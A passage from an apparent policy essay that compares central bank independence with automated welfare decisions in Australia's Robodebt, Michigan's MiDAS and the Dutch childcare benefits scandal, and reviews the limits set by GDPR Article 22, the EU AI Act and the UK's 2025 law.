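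Romelli's *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (2021) tested the causes again with data from 155 countries between 1972 and 2017. IMF loans still mattered, as did democratic reforms and the election of nationalist governments. Countries also moved towards the level of independence common in their region, and a country's first reforms helped bring about later ones. External pressure and bouts of inflation mattered more in developing economies, while cabinet changes and divisions within the government mattered more in rich ones.

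McNamara (2002) doubted that governments were responding to a real economic need. She argued that inflation was a less severe problem than the case for delegation implied, and that the benefits of delegation were uncertain. In her view, political leaders chose independent central banks because the model had become a symbol of sound government, which was attractive when the economy was uncertain. Such emulation would explain why governments with quite different problems passed similar laws.

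Romelli's results fit this explanation only in part. Reforms tended to follow high inflation, when a government would want a cure and might also want to look respectable. But banking, currency and debt crises did not lead to such reforms. Those crises also create uncertainty, so we would expect reforms after them too if governments mainly wanted a symbol of competence. Governments seem to have chosen independence at least partly for its stated purpose of curbing inflation, even if they had little proof that it would work.

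The case also suggests that delegation can spread widely without military rivalry. No country was in danger because its neighbour's central bank had become independent, yet the practice reached most of the world. International lenders, investors and an influential group of economists supported it. If automated welfare decisions gained the same backing, they could spread without any threat from abroad.

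### Did independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) provides the best-known evidence, comparing sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. From 1955 to 1988, inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Political control made little difference to growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to lower inflation without harming either. Finance ministers in new post-Soviet states who relied on this comparison were learning from countries very unlike their own.

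A correlation cannot establish that independence lowers inflation, although the caption of Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart of the same data, says that more independent banks "tend to produce" lower inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists several objections to such evidence. One is that researchers may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation and missed the underlying one. If German voters particularly feared inflation, for example, that fear could explain both their central bank's independence and the low inflation. The report also questions how researchers turn legal texts into numbers and criticises them for mixing periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform very differently.

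A later study, *Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2016), added almost 100 countries that earlier studies had usually left out. It found that the links between independence and inflation, unemployment and growth depended heavily on which countries were in the sample. In the 2025 data, greater independence goes with lower inflation in every sample Garriga tried. It also goes with lower unemployment in the full sample, but in two of the three smaller samples that link is too weak to distinguish from chance. Garriga used these comparisons to check the data and did not present them as tests of cause and effect.

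The evidence makes it plausible that independence helps control inflation, but most of the governments that adopted it could not have known it would work for them. If governments treat AI the same way, a few good results from well-run administrations could persuade many others with much worse records and staff to follow.

### Reversals and political pressure

Governments have also taken authority back. Of the 174 reforms since 2000, 42 (24%) reduced central bank independence, compared with 32 of 252 (about 13%) before 2000. Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela made large net cuts to independence between 2000 and 2023, while Croatia, Morocco and Pakistan were among the countries that increased it. Garriga concludes that central banks' status still depends on political contests, not only on diffusion and inertia.

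Two changes made independence easier to question. Inflation was low in most rich countries from the mid-1980s to 2007, so protecting central banks from politicians seemed less urgent. Central banks then failed to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2007, and they responded to it with unconventional measures that went beyond controlling prices. Critics asked why unelected officials should make choices that affected inequality and employment.

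A government can also press a central bank without changing the law. The economist Carola Binder studied written accounts of relations between governments and central banks, and found in 2018 that on average about 10% of central banks faced political pressure, which was associated with higher inflation. Scores of legal independence don't measure this pressure, just as a rule requiring an official to approve an AI's decisions is little evidence of whether the official has time to read the file.

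In the most prominent recent case, President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In the example above, once workers had signed their contracts, a government that had appointed Rogoff's banker would still want more inflation than the banker allowed. Governments can therefore be expected to make such complaints even when the arrangement is working as intended.

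Trump went further in August 2025, when he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's board, after accusing her of mortgage fraud. She denies the accusation and calls it a pretext. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had removed a Federal Reserve official since Congress created the bank in 1913, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the bank's chair, over the cost of renovating its buildings. The department dropped the investigation after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell apparently decided to stay on as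 an ordinary governor so that Trump could not fill another seat.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could keep her post while she contested her dismissal. Mueller's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (2026) explained that the ruling was provisional and left open whether the fraud allegations, if true, could justify removing her. The same day, the court ruled six to three that presidents may dismiss the heads of other agencies that Congress had made independent. AP's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) quoted Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, who thought the Federal Reserve's independence had survived but was weaker now that it stood alone. Trump promised further action against Cook.

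In this case a court, a senator and an official who kept his seat slowed an elected president's attempt to regain influence over a delegated decision. Supporters of central bank independence welcome such delays. But if a legislature similarly protected an AI system from interference by ministers, that protection would also delay a minister who had found a serious fault and wanted to switch the system off.

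### People as delegates

None of these central bank studies was about AI, and the comparison has several limits. Central bankers have a narrow mandate, and a parliamentary committee can ask them why they raised rates. A government that dislikes their answers can appoint someone else when a term ends, or ask the legislature to change the law. Central bankers also usually make decisions at only a few meetings a year, so critics can respond to one decision before the next. An AI system running a benefits program, by contrast, could stop thousands of payments before the first appeal reached a judge.

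A central bank makes the government's promise to keep inflation low believable because its officials can refuse to cut rates before an election. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to appeal to rulers because it obeys them. If a minister can change the software's settings the week before the vote, the software does not bind the government. Someone else would have to control the settings, and that person or body would be the real equivalent of the central bank.

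Delegation to a central bank is probably also easier to reverse than delegation to AI. A finance ministry that regained control of interest rates could easily find economists who know how to set them, because universities and banks train economists whether or not the ministry does. A welfare ministry that had replaced its caseworkers with software would have no such outside supply of trained staff.

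## Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt)

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Officials had previously checked suspicious cases, but the government removed most of these checks to save money. Under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

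We know a lot about how this happened because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, could compel departments to hand over their emails. Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in her overview of the findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### How the software created debts

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. A mismatch was only a reason to look further. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, require the employer to supply details of the person's pay. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. Robodebt replaced most of this work with an automated procedure:

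1. The software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent the recipient a letter with instructions to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the job, or often over the whole year. This is *income averaging*.
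4. Where the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
5. The department took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

The error was in the third step. Australian law bases each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$13,000 in all, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. Suppose also, to simplify the rules, that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without penalty and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

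| | What happened | What averaging showed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while she worked | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| Earnings per fortnight while she claimed | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight while she claimed | A$500 | A$300 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights of benefit | A$0 | A$2,600 |

With the penalty, the department would demand A$2,860 from someone who owed nothing. Averaging also understated her earnings while she was working, but she received no benefit then, so the two errors could not cancel out. A man who claimed benefit all year and secretly earned A$500 every fortnight would have the same annual income, A$13,000, but would owe A$5,200. The department could not tell the two apart from the tax record alone, which is why compliance officers used to ask employers for details.

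Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit data for the royal commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that people who do not work standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. He told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### A backlog and a promised saving

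The idea came from officials who had more mismatches than they could check. According to emails quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), 260,000 people had mismatched records for a single year, and the department had enough staff to review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases. At that rate, the 866,857 unexamined matches from three earlier years would have taken about 29 years to clear. One senior official, Mark Withnell, estimated that an automated process would save nearly A$1 billion over four years.

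Ministers were receptive. The government had won office in 2013 promising to control the budget, and Scott Morrison, the new minister for social services, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May, the government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Holmes thought the estimate was obviously flawed because compliance officers had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and had probably found most of the money.

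Officials also received several warnings about the method. In July 2014 one of the department's own lawyers worried about accuracy and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. An official working on the plan commented that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In November a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that nobody could defend such debts in court. That department's in-house lawyers had similar concerns. Two of its officials later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had thought the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but had not told the other department. However, according to LSJ, a lawyers' journal, the policy department did say in January and February 2015 that the law needed to change.

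Morrison received this warning in a document he signed on 20 February. He agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes it needed. By 3 March they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, so ministers handed these decisions to software without an accurate description of what the software would do. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had gone away. She noted that making averaging legal would have required Parliament to change the benefit rules retrospectively, which would certainly have met opposition.

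Holmes found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to ensure that Cabinet knew what the proposal involved and that the proposal was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had the narrower task of deciding whether six people had acted corruptly. It concluded in 2026 that Withnell had intentionally misled the policy department while preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled an investigation in 2017. It found that Morrison and the other three had not acted corruptly. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

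### Recipients as the main check

Like a system with a human on the loop, Robodebt acted unless somebody stopped it, but stopping it was usually left to the recipient rather than an official. Some officials had expected internal reviews and appeals to catch inaccurate debts, but these relied on the recipient to notice the mistake and complain.

Many recipients could not do this. The department sometimes wrote to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed. People who logged in and confirmed the annual figure received no warning that the software would average it, and the debt notice did not explain the calculation.

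The department also kept recipients away from its staff, because the savings depended on it. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

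Newspapers soon ran many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom first learned of the debts from debt collectors. Holmes took evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued under the scheme, and she knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters.

### Why it took so long to stop

Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The department did pause it to fix some of the practical problems, but ministers attacked the people who complained and insisted that nothing about the method had changed. Several institutions could have corrected them:

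- **The Ombudsman**, who investigates complaints about government, asked the policy department for its legal advice. The department sent a new opinion in favour of averaging that cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion with a false explanation that the plan had since changed. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers then used his report to answer critics.
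- **The Administrative Appeals Tribunal**, which reviews official decisions, cancelled a number of debts on the grounds that an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The benefits department obeyed each ruling in the individual case and otherwise ignored it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.
- **Outside lawyers** at the firm Clayton Utz sent the policy department a draft opinion in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised or acted on it.

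The tribunal cases fit Niu's suggestion that capable administrations can deal with their failures out of public view. Each successful appeal showed that the method was unsound, but only to the department and the person who appealed.

Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling that could threaten hundreds of thousands of other debts. But the department also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who confirmed in September that averaged income could not normally prove a debt. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income information was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November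 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone, five years after the first written advice and nearly three years after the public outcry.

The people in charge delayed because they wanted the savings and had publicly defended the method, which made admitting the mistake more embarrassing the longer they waited. Lock-in played little part. The department still employed compliance officers who knew how to ask for payslips, and it could have stopped averaging without rebuilding anything.

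### What it cost

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese estimated that the government had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in debts against about 526,000 people, according to the transcript of *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, held when the royal commission reported. The government has since had to undo these debts and pay compensation in several stages.

| Year | What the government agreed to do | Amount |
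|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Refund about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| 2020 | Write off debts based on averaging | A$1.751 billion |
| 2020 | Pay interest under the first class action settlement, legal costs included | A$112 million |
| 2025 | Pay compensation under a second settlement | A$475 million |

According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the first settlement also barred the government from pursuing some claimants for invalid debts. The claimants appealed in 2024 because the royal commission had uncovered new evidence about what officials knew. The court set the original settlement aside and approved the new one on 23 June 2026. The headings of Beach's (2026) judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include "Fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence". The New Daily's *Australia’s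 biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs, and states that people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

The scheme also cost more than it saved. After several extensions, the government expected it to save A$4.7 billion, according to the news agency AAP. The royal commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up. It cost this much partly because the website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer questions.

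### Simple arithmetic

Robodebt did not need AI. Officials chose a rule and had a computer apply it to a very large number of people. The software divided a person's income by a number of fortnights, which anyone could do on paper. Because this required no judgment from the software, the case doesn't show whether officials would trust the judgment of a capable system. The task seemed to suit a machine by Goldfarb and Lindsay's test of plentiful data and defined judgment, but the plentiful data were annual incomes, not the fortnightly incomes the law required.

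Robodebt is better evidence of how readily a government will remove people from a decision. Australia did so with a crude tool to save money, without a rival forcing it to. Holmes's overview attributes the scheme to domestic politics and the budget, and mentions no country that Australia was copying. Authorities in Michigan and the Netherlands also automated the search for welfare fraud, but governments with similar budget problems can reach similar ideas independently.

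A more capable system might have avoided this mistake. The department stopped asking employers for payslips because it took too much staff time, and an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, might have made those enquiries for it. But a recipient with payslips and a calculator could show that a Robodebt was wrong, and the government still kept the scheme going for more than four years. Recipients would find it much harder to prove a mistake by a system whose reasoning nobody could check by hand.

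### What the law requires now

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to challenge decisions, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to audit such systems, and asked that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

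The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers the recommended changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman complete, but the general law on automation does not yet exist. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the government was still announcing that it would develop a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill introduced in September 2026, would make one mandatory. A separate change to privacy law requires openness about automated decisions. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, was consulting on this requirement in May 2026 through its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)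 Issues Paper* (2026).

OPC (2026), the office that drafts federal legislation, warns departments that Senate committees will examine any bill that allows automated decisions, including whether it would let a computer decide matters that call for discretion. This scrutiny would not have stopped Robodebt, because the government never put averaging in a bill.

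## Fraud detection in Michigan and the Netherlands, and the legal limits

Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the mistakes themselves, so an obvious remedy is to have an official check each case before the government acts. Two other automated searches for benefit fraud help show how well that check protects people. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, could accuse a person of fraud, set a penalty and collect the money without any official looking at the case. The Dutch tax authority used a model that only picked out benefit applications for officials to examine. Both governments wrongly accused tens of thousands of people.

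### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

Michigan wanted the system because it was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. As in Australia, the motive was to save money, and no rival was involved.

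The agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. A federal judge described the procedure in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020):

1. The software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the software recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency.
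3. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even if she had said that the mistake was unintentional.
4. The software issued its decision, usually at night. It ended any current benefits and demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest. It could then seize her tax refunds, and the agency could take part of her wages.

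The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed if-then rules that the agency had written, and it could not distinguish a lie from a mistake.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the case its name, had stopped claiming benefits in 2013. A former employer then said that she had left her job voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not answer it. A year later it ruled that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 for the overpayment and $28,380 as a penalty. Responding didn't always help. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund, as the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts. It later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

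A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. An examiner with a long queue would have had good reason to accept the software's recommendations, so even this safer design could have led to review in name only.

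### How often the findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, a 93% error rate in a review of some of the cases. The state later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported a somewhat lower but still very high error rate.

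| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. Including the cases that had gone to appeal, the state had accused 49,910 people of fraud.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the reversal rates understate how well MiDAS found overpayments. The harm came largely from treating an overpayment as proof of dishonesty, which ended people's benefits and multiplied what they owed. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt.

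Investigators may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in the cases they handled, because the agency did not choose those cases at random, and the evidence of fraud in them may have been stronger from the start. Investigators also had to apply the same rules as the software, so where a rule was wrong, they would make the same mistake. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the first 14,454 of the staff-assisted cases, 72% of the reversals came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, much the same mistake as Robodebt's.

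### Who stopped MiDAS

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer later testified that he had advised against the rules earlier and been ignored. In September the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, told her that an automated system may not decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit, according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In November the department formally found that the practice broke federal regulations.

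Michigan had less freedom than a national government would have, because federal money paid for running its unemployment programme. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, warned in 2016 that the state could lose that money (Michigan Public, 2016). Australia's benefits department had no such outside funder.

The state then accepted legal limits. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the human review it had introduced, and it passed a law against basing fraud findings only on a discrepancy identified by a computer. Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court first had to decide whether people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional rights, and in 2022 it ruled by four votes to three that they could. In January 2024 another court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal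 costs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable because they had not broken any clearly established law, according to a summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

Switching off one function was easy, but replacing the technology took much longer. In December 2023, the agency was still designing a successor to its decade-old online claims system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). This suggests that a practical way to protect against lock-in is to build systems that let an agency hand one decision back to its staff without losing the rest of the system.

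There is little sign that MiDAS started a cascade. Carr mentions similar trouble in Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho, but says those states automated to save time and money.

### A Dutch model that only advised

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013 the public learned that a gang had claimed Dutch benefits in the names of people from Bulgaria, and politicians demanded tougher checks. Around the same time, the tax authority, which then ran the benefits office, began using a risk classification model. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand.

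The model learned from earlier applications which features tended to go with errors. Until 2018, one feature it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this racial profiling, because people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. Removing citizenship from the model would not have solved the whole problem. The report warns about *proxies*, seemingly neutral facts, such as a postcode, that reveal a person's ethnicity or nationality. The model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, and an adult with a new number has often recently arrived from abroad.

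Caseworkers could see the application and ask the parents for documents, but Amnesty found that they received no explanation of the risk score. Suppose a caseworker opens the file of a Moroccan mother whose childcare invoices look normal. The caseworker could discount the score if she knew that the mother's nationality had raised it. If she knows only that the file was scored as risky, she may keep looking until she finds a missing receipt. She has full authority to approve the claim, more than anyone had under MiDAS, but she lacks the information she would need to judge whether the score is wrong.

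The officials also saw a distorted sample. If they examine more applications from foreigners, they will find more errors by foreigners, even if Dutch citizens make just as many. A model trained on those results may then appear to confirm that foreigners are a risk. Random checks would reveal the problem because they would also find errors in applications with low scores.

### How the law turned small errors into large debts

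The model determined which parents were more likely to be checked. The consequences for parents with incomplete paperwork depended on the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can prove they paid for all but €500 of the care. Under a proportional rule they would keep 11,500/12,000 of the benefit and repay about €417, but under the all-or-nothing rule they would have to repay the full €10,000. Officials could also label parents' conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, which kept the parents from repaying in affordable instalments.

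The same example can show how the two harms differ. Suppose that under the model, foreign parents who make this mistake have a 10% chance of being checked, and Dutch parents who make it have a 5% chance.

| | Expected repayment, foreign parents | Expected repayment, Dutch parents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All-or-nothing rule** | €1,000 | €500 | €500 |
| **Proportional rule** | €42 | €21 | €21 |

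A fair model would have removed the difference between the groups but left many parents with ruinous debts. A proportional rule would have prevented most of that financial harm, though not the discrimination. The existing rule also ruined families whom the model had not selected. In 2014, for example, a fraud team stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used in Eindhoven. Amnesty International's own *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, so commentators who treat the affair as mainly about an algorithm leave out most of the cause.

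The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), reached a similar judgment in December 2020. It blamed ministers and officials for the harsh approach, parliament for passing laws that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule for years. The country's highest administrative court had abandoned that rule only in October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed proportional repayment all along. Human judges had reviewed the decisions without correcting them, much as investigators in Michigan had applied a faulty rule.

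By early counts, about 26,000 parents were affected, and more than 60,000 people later applied for compensation. The government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. The political consequences were far more severe than those Australian or Michigan leaders faced, although the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

Officials stopped using the model in November 2019 because they needed its caseworkers to deal with a growing number of objections and complaints. They shut it down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet the requirements of European data protection law. The same month, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The state secretary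 for finance had already accepted the authority's conclusions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

Data protection law helped end the model, but only after years of use, and the wider practice continued. In May 2026 a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

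### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the best-known attempt by governments to limit this kind of delegation. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has three exceptions:

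- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- the person has given explicit consent;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

The last exception matters most for governments, because a state can use it to permit its own automation. The Netherlands, for instance, allows authorities to automate decisions necessary for a public task, as long as they don't involve profiling. Article 22 therefore lets a state delegate decisions but requires a law that parliament, the press and the courts can examine. Australia's ministers avoided that step when they approved Robodebt without new legislation.

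The word "solely" creates another gap. A European version of MiDAS would clearly have made decisions by automated means alone, but the Dutch benefits office could reply that an official had examined every file the model selected. A ministry whose staff sign 300 letters a day could make a similar argument.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree to a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company would be fully answerable, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

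Under the ruling, a system's actual influence on a decision matters, so an official's signature is no longer a sure defence. If a ministry's staff accept 99% of a system's recommendations, a claimant can argue that the system makes the decisions. But the court set no percentage, and staff might also agree that often because the system is usually right. It is unclear how much the ruling would have helped Dutch parents, since a high score led to an examination and not directly to a loss of benefit.

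People can use the right only if they know a system was involved. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) cite the Dutch national auditor's finding that only 5% of the AI systems public bodies reported to it appeared in the public register. They also describe SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, whose indicators the government kept secret. A Dutch court struck it down in 2020, partly because it was opaque.

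### The AI Act's duty of oversight and its delay

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further by regulating the quality of human review. Article 14 requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

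The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The Dutch model would probably have qualified, and its caseworkers would have had a strong claim to an explanation of the scores. MiDAS and Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act, because it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A government could therefore face stricter duties for a sophisticated system than for a crude one that did more damage.

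The duties for benefit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. It also said its wider package of changes would make European companies more competitive by cutting their administrative costs. Defenders of the delay say that forcing organisations to meet unfinished requirements would have caused expense and confusion without adding much safety. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, and the duty of oversight survived. But a ministry can buy a benefits system before the standards are ready, and people whom the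 system wrongly accuses in the meantime will not have the protection the Act promised.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 in its own law after leaving the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce on regulation recommended removing it, arguing that it made AI too burdensome to use. Ministers decided not to remove it entirely, and a later government replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

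| | Article 22 of the GDPR | British Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant decisions made by software alone** | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| **Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity** | Stricter conditions | Broad restrictions remain |
| **What counts as human involvement** | Left largely to courts and regulators | Must be "meaningful", and ministers can make rules about what that covers |
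| **What the person can do** | Ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision, in contract and consent cases | Learn of the decision, comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest it |

Defenders of the change point out that it spells out people's safeguards and that a token signature will not count as meaningful involvement. They also argue that organisations had avoided useful automation because they were unsure what Article 22 allowed. The Act is clearer than the law it replaced in one respect, since its text addresses nominal review.

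However, most of its safeguards work after the decision. Australian recipients also had a right to contest their debts, but many could not use it. A minister could use the power to define meaningful involvement to demand proper review or to accept a very quick one. The restrictions on sensitive data might not have stopped the Dutch model, because the law protects racial and ethnic origin but does not list nationality.

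### Competitiveness as a reason to loosen the rules

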